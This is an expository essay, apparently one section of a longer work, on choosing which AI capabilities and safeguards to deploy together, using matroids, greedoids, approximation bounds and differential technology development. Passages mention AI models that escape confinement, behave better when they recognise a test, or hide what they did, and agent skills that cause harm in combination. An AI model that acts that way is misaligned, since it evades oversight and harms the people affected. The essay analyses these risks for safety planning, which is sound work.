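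In the example, the positive values total 8. Deploying nothing means cutting the pipes to *a* and *b*, which have a total capacity of 8. The cut has a capacity of 13 for deploying *f* alone, 9 for *f* with one agent, and 5 for all three. Deploying all three gives the smallest cut, so the value of the best plan is 8 − 5 = 3.

The capacity of the smallest cut equals the largest amount of water that can flow from source to drain. Here 5 units can flow, 2.5 through each agent, so we can think of the two agents as splitting the cost of *f* equally, with 1.5 left over each. If *f* cost 9, only 8 units could flow through the agents, and the developer should build nothing. When many foundations overlap, calculating the flow also prevents the same part of a product's value from being counted toward two foundations. Standard software can solve such problems with thousands of items.

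The method can also handle the guarded capability. The 9 units of harm that its safeguard prevents become a third item worth 9, with the capability (−4) and the safeguard (−1) as its prerequisites. The best permitted set is then all three items, worth 9 − 4 − 1 = 4. The same approach works for any group of items that produces a bonus. It doesn't work for items that duplicate or conflict with each other, because the penalty would be a separate item and the method would leave it out of the plan.

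So complements do not always make planning hard. The closure method starts with a list of the items that belong together, which the planner with 40 items did not have.

### Why a limit makes the problem hard

The closure method does not let the developer control how many items it selects. Suppose each capability is worth 1 and needs two safeguards, and the developer can maintain only k safeguards. If each safeguard is a point and each capability is a link between the two safeguards it needs, the best plan is the set of k points with the most links among them. Finding that set is the densest k-subgraph problem.

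A set of k points can have at most k(k − 1)/2 links, one for each pair. Deciding whether some k points reach this maximum is the clique problem, which is NP-complete. A fast method that always found the best k safeguards would solve it, so no such method exists unless P = NP.

A developer who adds one safeguard at a time has no basis for choosing the first, because no safeguard supports any capability on its own. If the list of safeguards is short, the developer can compare whole sets instead. There are 593,775 ways to choose six safeguards from 30, and a computer can quickly count the capabilities that each set supports. Unlike the searches in the last section, this one needs no tests of real systems once the developer knows the prerequisites.

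### Greedoids and strong exchange

Greedoids include both matroids and prerequisite orders, and they allow a limit on the number of items. They are families of permitted sequences with two properties:

1. If a sequence is permitted, so is the part of it up to any point.
2. If one permitted sequence is longer than another, some item in the longer one can go at the end of the shorter one.

The second property is close to the third matroid condition. But a greedoid doesn't require that a permitted set stay permitted when you remove an arbitrary item, so it can describe a capability that needs a safeguard.

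The greedy method can do very badly on a greedoid, even if every value is fixed and none is negative. Suppose the developer may deploy two items. Items *c* and *d* are worth 1 each, while *f* is worth nothing but unlocks *a*, which is worth 4. The greedy method takes *c* and *d* for a total of 2, while taking *f* and then *a* would give 4. The gap grows with the value of *a*, since the method would still get 2 if *a* were worth 400.

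Korte and Lovász showed in 1984 that the greedy method finds the best full-length sequence for every choice of fixed values if and only if the greedoid has a property called strong exchange. Let B be the set of items in a full-length sequence, and let A be a smaller permitted set inside B. Suppose an item x outside B could come next after A. Strong exchange requires B to contain an item y, not in A, that could also come next after A and that can be replaced with x in B to give a permitted set.

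One direction has a short proof. Suppose everything the greedy method has chosen so far belongs to some best set B, but its next choice, x, does not. By strong exchange, x can replace some y in B that was also available at that step. The method chose x, so x is worth at least as much as y, and so replacing y with x gives another best set. Applying this at each step shows that the method finishes with a best set.

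In the example, strong exchange fails at the first step. The best set is *f* and *a*, but the greedy method picks *c*. The only item in the best set that is available at that point is *f*, and replacing *f* with *c* would leave *a* without its prerequisite.

Some problems in which order matters still have strong exchange. Suppose a company builds a cable network outwards from one station, so each new cable must connect a new site to the network. If it always lays the cheapest cable available, it ends up with the cheapest complete network.

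Faigle, in *The Greedy Algorithm as a Combinatorial Principle*, instead restricts the values so that an item is never worth more than its prerequisites. Then the greedy method finds the best sequence for every choice of values exactly when two conditions hold. First, if one permitted sequence is longer than another, we can add to the shorter one either an item from the longer one or something that comes before such an item in the order. Second, if we shorten the list of available items without removing a prerequisite of any remaining item, each remaining item that appeared in every longest sequence must still do so.

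Any prerequisite order with a limit of k items meets both conditions. The method works here because, with ties broken suitably, the k most valuable items already include all their prerequisites. Single steps are therefore safe for a developer whose foundations are at least as valuable as anything they unlock. A general model might qualify if it sells well and is also the base for several minor products. The secure environment does not qualify, because it is worth −5 and unlocks agents worth 4.

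### When something else can meet a prerequisite

Requirements are often less specific than a prerequisite order suggests. A payments agent may need an account's balance before each payment, but it doesn't need a separate record of the balance if it has complete records of money in and out. Streit and Garg call such requirements functional and propose "matroidal prerequisite systems" to represent them.

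A system of this kind combines a prerequisite order with a matroid. The matroid describes which items make others redundant. A set covers an item if adding that item would not increase the size of the largest non-redundant set it contains. For example, any two of the three account records cover the third. A sequence is permitted if none of its items is redundant and if, for each item x and each prerequisite y of x, one of two things is true:

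- the items before x already cover y;
- x and y are interchangeable at that point, meaning that adding either would cover exactly the same items.

There is also a compatibility condition. Whenever a permitted sequence covers an item, it must also cover that item's prerequisites.

In the account example, let *y* be the balance, *p* money in, *q* money out and *x* the payments agent, with *y* as the prerequisite of *x*. The sequences *y*, *x* and *p*, *q*, *x* are both permitted, even though the second never includes *y*. The sequence *p*, *x* is not permitted, because money in alone does not determine the balance.

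Two numbers measure how complicated such a system is. One of them, Δ, is found by taking each item together with everything that comes before it in the order and counting the items in the largest non-redundant set among them. Δ is the highest of these counts. In the example, Δ is 2, for the agent and the balance. If there are no prerequisites, Δ is 1.

The other number, λmax, measures substitution. Write r(X) for the size of the largest non-redundant set within X. For any way of splitting the full list E into two parts, X and the rest, calculate

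λ(X) = r(X) + r(E − X) − r(E).

This is how much function the two parts share, and λmax is its highest value over all splits. In the example, splitting *p* from the other three gives 1 + 3 − 3 = 1, and no other split gives more. If nothing can substitute for anything else, λmax is 0.

When values are fixed and none is negative, Streit and Garg give fast methods that get within a factor of min{Δ, 1 + λmax} of the best plan. In the example this factor is 2, so the methods achieve at least half the best plan's value. They find the best plan exactly if there are no prerequisites or no substitutes. If value is monotone and submodular, the factor is 2 + λmax. Streit and Garg also give a randomised method whose factor is about 1.6Δ² on average. None of these guarantees covers a foundation with a negative value, such as the secure environment.

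The method behind the factor Δ goes through the items from most to least valuable, at first ignoring the order. It keeps an item if a permitted sequence would have to be longer to cover it as well as the items already kept. It then inserts missing items until the whole sequence is permitted. Counting each kept item's value once for every extra step it requires gives a total of at least the value of the best plan. Each item requires at most Δ extra steps, so counting its value only once still gives at least 1/Δ of the best plan's value. The method for 1 + λmax is a modified greedy method that can also insert items earlier in the sequence. Like the insertion method of Bernardini and colleagues, both methods can produce a plan, but a developer can't use them if it releases each item as soon as it is chosen.

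### Sensors on a bridge

Streit and Garg illustrate the ordinary greedy method with the example of sensors that detect damage to a bridge. Engineers first install one of two sets of clock hardware, *t₁* or *t₂*. They can then add baseline sensors, *a₁* and *a₂*, which show how each part of the bridge normally vibrates, and anomaly sensors, *s₁* to *s₄*, which need the right baseline measurements. A full sequence has four items. The weights are 0 for *t₂* and *a₂*, 1 for *t₁*, *a₁*, *s₁* and *s₂*, and 3 for *s₃* and *s₄*.

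The greedy method takes *t₁* and then *a₁*, because *a₂* is worth nothing. It then takes *s₁* and can add *s₃* only at the end, for a total of 6. If it had chosen *a₂* second, it could then have added both *s₃* and *s₄*. The weights of that sequence add up to 1 + 0 + 3 + 3 = 7, although Streit and Garg give its value as 8.

In general, the greedy method guarantees only about 1/r of the best value in these systems, where r is the length of a full sequence. It does at least that well because every item becomes available at some point in every full sequence. When the most valuable item is available, the method takes it or an item of equal value, and no sequence of r items can be worth more than r times that value.

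This availability could let a developer release its final capability without the required safeguards. With a simple limit on the number of items, any new item in last place completes the coverage, so the definition treats it as interchangeable with its missing prerequisites. Streit and Garg avoid this by adding a dummy item that requires everything else and is so valuable that every best sequence ends with it. This works for exact solutions, but an approximate method could get most of its guaranteed value from the dummy.

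The matroid also describes many real safeguards poorly. In a matroid, if one item makes another redundant, given what is already in place, the reverse must also be true. But a monitor of all an agent's actions makes a monitor of its emails redundant, while the email monitor doesn't make the broader one redundant. The rule against redundant items also excludes backups.

### The hardness theorem and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

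Streit and Garg also argued that better methods could not improve much on these guarantees. They showed how to turn any densest k-subgraph problem into a problem about a matroidal prerequisite system that is equally hard to approximate. Their theorem states that no fast method can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than every fixed power of the smaller of Δ and λmax, which rules out constant and logarithmic factors.

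The theorem assumes the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3SAT, the logic problem of setting n variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three variables. The ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis is that solving this problem takes time exponential in n. The gap version is that it takes exponential time even to distinguish lists that can be fully satisfied from lists in which every setting breaks at least some fixed fraction of the conditions. Any method that solves 3SAT can also make this distinction, so if the ordinary hypothesis is false, the gap version is too.

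In October 2026, five months after Streit and Garg's paper, OpenAI proved that the ordinary hypothesis is false. Fortnow discusses the result in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog, *Computational Complexity* (2026). Streit and Garg's hardness theorem therefore rests on a false assumption, as does a weaker version that assumes only the ordinary hypothesis. The theorem's conclusion could still be true. The refutation also doesn't give planners a faster method in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the version of the algorithm with the best proven bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store.

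Much of the evidence that densest k-subgraph is hard to approximate still holds under a weaker assumption. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes a return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990 and proves it equivalent to the statement that no method solves 3SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)), for any fixed ε above 0. The algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic take time 2 to the power of roughly n·log log n/√(log n), which is too slow to contradict this. Manurangsi showed in October 2026 that, under the same assumption, no fast method for densest k-subgraph can guarantee a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) on networks of n points. This factor grows faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any power of n.

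If Streit and Garg's conversion preserves approximation factors as they describe, Manurangsi's result should still rule out constant and logarithmic factors for their systems. The replacement assumption could also be disproved. Karthik and Minzer (2026) adopted it in *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds under Almost ETH for Approximating Euclidean k-means* for a result on grouping data points, after ChatGPT 5.6 Sol disproved the more specialised assumption behind an earlier version.

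OpenAI's other recent results do not settle how well densest k-subgraph can be approximated. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to approximate, but has no heading for densest k-subgraph. A stronger conjecture, the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis, says that it is hard to recognise whether a network contains a small group of points with few links to the rest. If true, it would rule out approximating densest k-subgraph within any constant factor. *Two (2+ε)-Approximation Algorithms for Minimum Spanning Tree Interdiction* (November 2026) still treats it as an assumption. Finding the exact best set is hard unless P = NP, whether or not these hypotheses are true.

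### Safeguards that need a risky model

A developer may need a capable AI model to build the safeguards for that model. Human researchers may be too slow to work out how to monitor a much more capable system, or may be unable to test a monitor until they have a model that tries to evade it. If the developer isn't allowed to run the model without the safeguard, and nobody can build the safeguard without the model, each is a prerequisite for the other. No permitted set contains either one, so planning ahead can't help unless the developer relaxes one of the requirements.

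One option is to accept some risk for a time. Suppose running the model without the safeguard for safety research has a value of −5. The safeguard would then subtract 1 from the plan's value and allow a general release worth 6. The plan's total value is −5 − 1 + 6 = 0, so it breaks even only if the research is certain to succeed.

A weaker model working with human experts may supply enough research ability to develop the safeguard, so the full model may not be necessary. Alternatively, the developer could confine the strong model by running it only internally, without internet access and with people reviewing its work. Suppose confinement improves the value of the research step from −5 to −2, and success, which has probability p, adds 5. The plan's expected value is then −2 + 5p, which is positive if p is above 40 percent. If using a weaker model gives the step a value of −0.5, the chance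 of success only has to be above 10 percent. The developer can also try the weaker model first and turn to the confined one if it fails. In all these cases, the research step fails the net-benefit test because its immediate value is negative.

Recent mathematics gives some support to both versions of the reply. The weaker ChatGPT 5.6 proved a result that Karthik and Minzer needed, but only after they "spoon fed" it a lot of expert help. ChatGPT 6 then extended their work to a related problem in one attempt. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came from an unreleased internal model, so people outside the company benefited from the model's work without having access to the model.

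Safeguards are harder to check than proofs. According to *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz spent weeks working to understand that proof with colleagues and GPT-6 Astra. But mathematicians can write a proof in a form that a program can check step by step, while no program can confirm that a monitor will catch a deceptive model. A developer would also have little reason to trust a monitor designed by a model with the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release, since GPT-6.1 Astra tried to hide what it had done.

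Models about as capable as people have limited means of causing a catastrophe, so there may be a period when they can do useful safety research at fairly low risk. But the same models can speed up work on capabilities, which may be easier to automate because success is easier to measure. Stronger models could then arrive before the safeguards. To benefit from the weaker models, a developer would have to reserve enough of those models' work for safety. This is a form of differential technology development, the policy of advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

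## The middle course: deciding on small bundles or a fixed order

A developer that judges each item on its own can miss a capability that is worth releasing only with its safeguard, and one that plans everything may need to know more than it can learn from testing. If each item works together with only a few others, the developer can take a middle course by judging each item along with the few that make it more valuable, and releasing one small bundle at a time.

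### Counting helpers

Feige and Izsak (2013), in *Welfare Maximization and the Supermodular Degree*, introduced the supermodular degree, d, which is the largest number of helpers that any item has. An item y is a helper of x if, for some set S, adding x to S + y gains more than adding x to S. In their example, each new pair of shoes may be worth less than the last, but a left shoe still makes its right shoe more valuable. The degree is 0 for substitutes and 1 for shoes that each match only one other, however many pairs there are.

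If x helps y, then y helps x, because the condition rearranges to V(S + x + y) + V(S) > V(S + x) + V(S + y), which stays the same when x and y are swapped. The capabilities that a shared safeguard helps therefore also count as its helpers. If one monitor covers 20 capabilities, each capability may have only one helper, but the monitor has 20, so d is 20.

Feldman and Izsak (2014), in *Constrained Monotone Function Maximization and the Supermodular Degree*, give a greedy method that uses these lists of helpers:

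1. For each item not yet deployed, consider every group made up of that item and none, some or all of its helpers.
2. Leave out any group that the constraint would not allow alongside what is already in place.
3. Add the whole group with the largest joint gain, and repeat until nothing more fits.

This method would find both the guarded capability and the foundation that is worthwhile only with two agents, because each group consists of one item and its helpers.

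If adding an item never lowers value, the method guarantees at least 1/(d + 2) of the best plan's value under any matroid constraint. A limit on the number of items is one such constraint, and for it Feldman and Izsak prove a better bound of 1 − e^(−1/(d + 1)) using a slightly more elaborate version of the method.

| d | Any matroid | Limit on the number of items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 63% |
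| 1 | 33% | 39% |
| 2 | 25% | 28% |
| 5 | 14% | 15% |
| 20 | 5% | 5% |

Single steps guarantee nothing once d reaches 1, because a left shoe and a right shoe may each be worthless alone.

The proof of the matroid bound starts with the best plan, O, and tracks how much value is lost as the method's choices replace its items. Each round adds at most d + 1 items, and each of those forces out at most one item of O. Removing an item o lowers the value by no more than the gain from adding o together with its helpers that remain in O, since only its helpers can raise its gain. The method could have added exactly that group, and it chose one with at least as large a gain. So the loss in each round is at most d + 1 times the gain in that round. When the method finishes, only its own set is left, and the total loss is at most d + 1 times the value of that set. V(O) is therefore at most d + 2 times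 the value the method achieves.

A small version of Feldman and Izsak's worst case shows how the method can fall this far short. Three products can each run one monitor. Product 1 can monitor for stolen passwords or malicious code, product 2 for stolen passwords or fraud, and product 3 only for stolen passwords. Covering each kind of attack is worth 1, however many monitors look for it, but running password monitors in both products 1 and 2 adds another 0.01 because they share data. The method chooses those two monitors together because they gain 1.01, while any other group it considers gains 1. Product 3's monitor then adds nothing, so the total stays at 1.01. The best plan covers all three kinds of attack, for a value of 3.

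The guarantee applies to harm prevented, or to benefit when something else controls harm, but not to net value. The example of the general-purpose model that made ten harmless tools redundant is a counterexample even with d = 0. No item in it helps another, so the bundle method is the same as the ordinary rule and still gets a net value of 1.1 instead of 10. Feldman and Izsak leave open the case where adding an item can lower the value.

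### The cost of looking ahead

Forty items form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. At one test a day, a developer would need more than two years for the pairs and 27 years for the triples, and releasing anything might change the results. A list of helpers makes the search much shorter. If no item has more than three helpers, there are at most 40 × 8 = 320 groups to consider in each round.

Feldman and Izsak assume that the planner can look up each item's helpers. As with gross substitutes, the developer has to identify them from how the items work, because there are too many combinations of other items to test, about 275 billion for each pair.

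The supermodular degree can also exaggerate the difficulty. Suppose a capability needs any one of 20 interchangeable monitors. It has 20 helpers, although a second monitor adds nothing. *Capturing Complementarity in Set Functions by Going Beyond Submodularity/Subadditivity* (2018) instead uses supermodular width, the size of the largest group of helpers that adds more than any smaller group within it. Here the width is 1, so the developer only needs to try single items and pairs. When a developer divides items among several recipients, such as safeguards among products, this method guarantees 1/(width + 2) of the best value. The single monitor that covers 20 capabilities still has a width of 20, because each additional capability makes it more useful.

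Choosing small bundles can fail badly even when every interaction involves only two items, if there are many interactions. Suppose a developer may deploy ten items, and value comes only from pairs. In one group of ten items, every pair is worth 1, so the whole group is worth 45. Another ten items form five separate pairs worth 1.1 each. A developer that always adds the best pair takes these five pairs and ends with 5.5, about 12 percent of the best possible value.

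*Supermodular Maximization with Cardinality Constraints* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that when all value comes from complements that interact in groups of at most r, adding r items at a time has a guarantee that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k^(r − 1), or 1/k for pairs, where k is the limit on the number of items. The paper also analyses the reverse method, which starts with everything deployed and repeatedly removes the item that contributes least. In the example, this method would remove the separate pairs first and leave the group worth 45. A developer could run it on a computer model of its safeguards, but would be unlikely to run it on real deployments because it would have to start by deploying every capability on its list.

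With a full list of helpers, the developer would also find the group of ten, since each member has the other nine as helpers. But it would have to consider 512 groups for each of those items, and this number doubles with every additional helper. *Weakly Submodular Functions* (2014) mentions simple functions based on pairs for which the supermodular degree has no fixed limit. Feldman and Izsak describe an extreme case, a hidden valuable set much like the one among 40 items in the earlier example. Every item helps every other, so the developer can't use the list of helpers to tell which set is valuable.

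### Partial enumeration under a harm ceiling

Under a harm ceiling, looking a few items ahead is useful even for substitutes. One danger, as in the earlier example, is that a small item crowds out a large, valuable one. Partial enumeration deals with this by trying many starting points:

1. Start from each allowed set of at most two items.
2. From each start, keep adding the item with the most added benefit per unit of harm among those that still fit.
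3. Choose the best of the resulting sets.

If each item adds a fixed amount of harm and benefits are monotone and submodular, this method guarantees at least 63 percent of the best plan's benefit. Sviridenko proved the same guarantee in 2004 for starts of up to three items. Feldman and Nutov (2020), in *Practical Budgeted Submodular Maximization*, and Kulik, Schwartz and Shachnai (2021), in *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy*, independently showed that starts of up to two items are enough.

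Starting from the right pair limits the loss when an item of the best plan no longer fits. Suppose the starting pair is the best plan's two most valuable items, chosen one after the other by marginal gain. Any later item of the best plan adds no more value than either of them did, so leaving it out loses at most half the pair's value.

For 40 items, there are 10,701 possible starting sets of up to three items but only 821 of up to two. Trying all 821 can still take about 600,000 evaluations, which is feasible with estimates on a computer but impossible with real systems. Feldman and Nutov show that starting from one item is nearly as good. If the developer also tries adding one other item to each intermediate set, the guarantee is 61.7 percent, for about 31,000 evaluations. The developer can use fewer evaluations by running the method once from nothing and taking the better of its result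 and the best single item. This guarantees about 43 percent.

These guarantees no longer hold if harms compound, so that each item does more harm when others are in place. Srivastava and Teng (2026) show in *Submodular Maximization under Supermodular Constraint* that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee any constant fraction of the best benefit in this case, even if every item's benefit is fixed. For instance, if harm comes from conflicting pairs of items and the ceiling allows no harm, the developer has to find the largest set without a conflict, which is hard even to approximate.

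Srivastava and Teng recover a guarantee by limiting how much harms compound. They divide the harm a group does alone by the harm it adds on top of another group that is no more harmful, and define the curvature γ as 1 minus the smallest such ratio. If harm grows with the square of the number of items, ten items do 100 units of harm alone and add 300 on top of ten others, so γ is 2/3. In this example, repeatedly adding the item with the most benefit per unit of harm until the total reaches the ceiling guarantees 28 percent of the best possible benefit. But the last item can take the total past the ceiling, and the proven limit on the overshoot is four times the ceiling. That may be tolerable for a spending budget, but a regulator could hardly accept it for a safety limit.

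### Conditional packages

The simplest bundle in practice is a release condition, under which a developer may deploy a capability only with a named safeguard. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, proposed something similar for advanced nanotechnology. If machines that could build almost anything arrived before a defence against dangerous self-replicating devices, governments would have to stop the machines from spreading until reliable countermeasures were in use. Bostrom thought this would require thorough monitoring and temporary limits on their use, but not necessarily a ban. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra with stronger cyber protections was a similar bundle.

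Judging a package by its total value can let in an item that makes the package worse. Suppose a developer adds an unrelated feature worth −3 to the capability and safeguard that are worth 4 together. The package still passes the net-benefit test, with a value of 1. The developer can find the harmful item by checking how much value each one adds when it is added last. The feature adds −3, the capability 5 and the safeguard 8, so the developer should remove only the feature.

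The condition must also continue to apply after release, because the case for deploying the capability no longer holds if the safeguard stops working. A condition that names a type of safeguard without saying how well it must perform is also weak, because a developer could satisfy it with a monitor that catches very little.

### Testing combinations in confinement

Before releasing a bundle, the developer can run it in a closed environment with copies of everything already in use. If the confinement holds, the developer can measure the combined effects without exposing the public to them.

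Confinement may not hold. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, considers it far more feasible to control an advanced AI system's motivations than to confine an unruly one. A confined test may also be misleading, because a model that recognises a simulation, as GPT-6 Astra often seemed to, may behave better there than outside it.

The developer can weigh the danger of a test against its expected benefit. Suppose testing the guarded capability has a 1 percent chance of an escape that does 10 units of harm, for an expected harm of 0.1. If the safeguard works, the pair is worth 4 units, so the test is worthwhile if the safeguard has more than a 2.5 percent chance of working. But testing all 780 pairs at the same risk would do 78 units of expected harm, and most of the pairs would probably have no value. The developer should therefore test only the combinations it has some reason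 to expect will work.

Confinement works well when an accident would do limited harm, but much less well when a single escape could be catastrophic. If an escape could do 10,000 units of harm, the expected harm from a single test would be 100 units, and nothing in this example would justify that. The developer could try the safeguard on a weaker model first, as in the earlier case of safeguards that need a risky model. It could also apply the harm ceiling to both tests and releases.

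### Differential technology development

A package only works if someone can withhold the capability until the safeguard is ready. Bostrom doubted that this was possible for long, because it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. For some technologies, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But governments and researchers can influence how fast different technologies develop, and so perhaps which comes first. Bostrom called this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons. He considered an advance neutral for security if it helped attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country made it.

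The guarded capability shows how much the order of release can matter. Suppose the values in its table are yearly, so the capability is worth −4 a year alone and 4 a year with its safeguard. If it arrives three years before the safeguard, the total value over those years is −12. Delaying the capability until the safeguard is ready raises that total to 0. Bringing the safeguard forward by three years raises it to 12, minus the cost of speeding up the safeguard.

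Sandberg connects the idea to the "technology completion conjecture", also from Bostrom. According to this conjecture, unless technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If the conjecture holds, everyone ends up with the whole list E, only the order is undecided, and a developer that rejects an item only delays it.

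The history of bans gives this some support. Sandberg finds that bans work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body can decide and enforce. None of the bans Sandberg reviews held completely. Speeding up protection requires less agreement than a ban does. Suppose each of ten organisations has an independent 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous technology by mistake. The chance that at least one does is about 65 percent. The same calculation applies if each has an independent 10 percent chance of funding a protective technology, and one funder may be enough.

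Some protective technologies, such as the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, make a dangerous technology safer. These are complements, because they are worth more once the dangerous technology exists. Others are substitutes that replace the dangerous technology, as clean energy can replace fossil fuels. If a substitute arrives early, people gain less from the dangerous technology and may never adopt it widely.

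Order can also affect how well a safeguard works. The US military resisted the locks on its nuclear weapons for years, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. Sandberg treats this as an example of safety technology that is ineffective when added late. In such cases, the order changes the value of the final set, as it did with the three products and eight customers.

Sandberg thinks the approach works best when a protective technology acts directly on a well-understood danger and funding can speed up the technology's development. The approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. This is a serious limitation for AI, although Sandberg still recommends advancing AI safety methods ahead of AI capabilities.

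### Ordering AI capabilities

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a short note marked as work in progress, applies the idea within AI. It treats AI research as the most worrying capability, because automating it could make progress too fast for people to manage. It proposes giving an international project a monopoly on very large training runs aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at producing other potentially catastrophic technologies. Companies could still build other advanced systems. Governments would use grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments to speed up AI for forecasting, policy analysis, negotiation and education, so that decision-makers have better help before the most dangerous systems arrive.

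This order works only if developers can build the helpful capabilities without the prohibited ones. Forethought acknowledges that others might be able to turn a permitted model into a prohibited one with further training. It still thinks the helpful capabilities could well be worth a little more risk from dangerous ones, a trade-off that a no-added-harm test would not allow. The proposal has also become harder to carry out because AI already does a growing share of the research at leading companies.

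In *Preparing for Launch*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Fist, Burga and Hwang assume less about whether capabilities can be separated. They argue that the same AI ability often has both an offensive and a defensive use, and that targeted work, such as making useful data available, could change which use people develop first. In cybersecurity, defenders can deploy new tools quickly, so speeding up defence may be enough. In parts of biology, a pandemic could spread faster than people could deploy vaccines or air disinfection, so they would also restrict access to dangerous capabilities, for instance by having DNA synthesis companies screen orders.

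They suggest using a company's internal use of a new model as an early warning. If the model shows a dangerous biological ability, governments could stockpile protective equipment before similar models become widely available, provided the gap is long enough. Acting too early can also be wasteful. Proving mathematically that all the software in critical infrastructure is secure would have been extremely expensive when they wrote, but better AI could make it cheap. They also criticise the original idea of differential development for considering only risks. Jacob Trefethen, who makes grants in global health, lists achievable medical technologies that could together save about 3.6 million lives a year, and a plan that delayed them would also do great harm.

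### Predicting which items interact

Bundles and fixed orders both depend on knowing which items affect one another, and people have a poor record of predicting this. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors saw no reason to classify Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar. American engineers later used a translation of it to develop stealth bombers. Fist and colleagues point out that the chips used to train AI descend from video game hardware, and that Google's language research, which produced the design behind most leading models, began as a way to improve search results. Twenty years ago, a planner listing the technologies relevant to advanced AI could easily have left out both.

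Sandberg replies that some interactions are much easier to foresee than others. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than conventional ones before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Foresight is also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly, since people can learn from earlier versions. People who disagree about whether a technology is good may still agree about what would make it safer. Fist and colleagues accept that forecasting is extremely difficult, so they reject a single master plan in favour of a strategy that changes as AI does. Their strategy is more realistic than a fixed order, but it loses the guarantee that came from knowing every item's helpers.

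Some mistakes about interactions also do more harm than others. A developer that overlooks a useful pair loses its benefit. If it overlooks that two harmless tools are dangerous together, it may still discover the danger when it tests the second tool alongside everything already in use. A government that funds a technology because it looks protective has no such test, since the dangerous combination may come years later from people it has never heard of, as it did with Ufimtsev's equations.

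## Whether real AI capabilities and safeguards are substitutes or complements

Developers can measure some interactions instead of predicting them. The simplest test compares four deployments: neither item, each item alone, and both together. For items *a* and *b*, the interaction is

I = V(both) + V(neither) − V(*a* alone) − V(*b* alone).

A capability and a safeguard behave as substitutes if I is negative and as complements if it is positive. For the guarded capability, I is 4 + 0 + 4 + 1 = 9, so the two behave as complements. A result like this holds only given what else was in use during the test, but the guarantees for substitutes require that I is never positive, whatever else is in use.

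Since V = B − H, joint benefits raise I and joint harms lower it. Suppose one tool reads a user's files and another publishes web pages. Each has a benefit of 2 and does no harm alone, so their separate values add up to 4. Together they have a benefit of 6. If the pair does 1 unit of harm, I is 5 − 4 = 1 and the tools are complements. If it does 5 units, I is 1 − 4 = −3 and they are substitutes. A researcher therefore needs to measure both the benefit and the harm of a pair to tell whether the tools are complements or substitutes.

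### Tools that need each other

The largest count of joint benefits comes from Spera, who examined 900 records of AI agents carrying out tasks with several tools. A record contains a joint dependency if some step needs two or more capabilities at once, as in the travel-booking example. This was true of 47.4 percent of the 500 records from the ToolBench dataset and 36.5 percent of the 400 from TaskBench, for a total of 383 records, or 42.6 percent.

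A program labelled the ToolBench records, marking a capability as jointly dependent if a group of capabilities in the record enables it and no chain of single-input steps would have reached it. As a check, two people labelled 50 of the records by hand. Their agreement (Cohen's κ) was 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. This suggests that people can apply the definition consistently, but it does not measure how often the program is wrong, and Spera accepts that the program may count too many dependencies or too few. TaskBench already includes tool graphs that people have verified, so its labels need less guesswork. Its rate of joint dependence is 11 points lower than ToolBench's, perhaps because its tasks are different or because the program overcounts.

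Spera plans to repeat the count on two more datasets, AgentBench and Gorilla, and lists both results as pending. AgentBench should be more informative because its operating-system and database tasks include formal statements of what each action requires. Researchers can compare the program's labels with those statements and count its errors in both directions.

Even perfect labels would show only that tools need each other to complete tasks. Tools can depend on each other in a harmless task, such as booking a holiday, so the counts don't measure H. They support the view that benefits are often complementary, but they don't show how much of a task's value depends on the joint step.

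### Tools that are dangerous together

Two groups have since looked for joint harms directly. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied "skills" (add-on packages that give an agent new abilities) from a public registry. They listed ten dangerous combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data out. Of 1,520 skills, 651 had none of these combinations on their own. Of the 211,575 pairs that those 651 skills form, an automatic scanner flagged 22.25 percent as having a dangerous combination between them.

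A person reviewed 200 flagged cases, and the results imply that about 18 percent of all flagged cases are real and the rest are false alarms. Wang and colleagues estimate from this that about 4 percent of the pairs are risky, and that the share is unlikely to be far above 6.8 percent.

Even at a rate of 4%, risky pairs add up across a collection. On average, ten skills chosen at random would include nearly two risky pairs among their 45, and each skill would conflict with about 26 of the other 650. As in the earlier example with web browsing, a skill that sends data out can conflict with many file-reading skills that don't conflict with one another. Under a ban on risky pairs, releasing skills one at a time could therefore easily lead to a dead end.

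Installing a risky pair of skills did not make models more willing to misbehave. Wang and colleagues gave six models the same harmful request three times each, changing only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 11 of 18 with the risky pair. However, this control measured what the models agreed in writing to do, and the main danger of an extra permission is that it lets a model carry out what it has agreed to.

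In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) measured actions in a simulated environment, testing pairs of skills separately and together. In each pair, one skill could only look things up and the other could change something, such as a permission or a device setting. Averaged over nine models, harm occurred in 0 percent of trials with the first skill alone, 1.4 percent with the second alone and 33.6 percent with both, even under ordinary instructions that did not ask for a harmful chain of actions. The interaction in harm is therefore about 32 percentage points. Part of that comes from the scoring, because a trial counts as a full success only if one skill acts on a target the other found.

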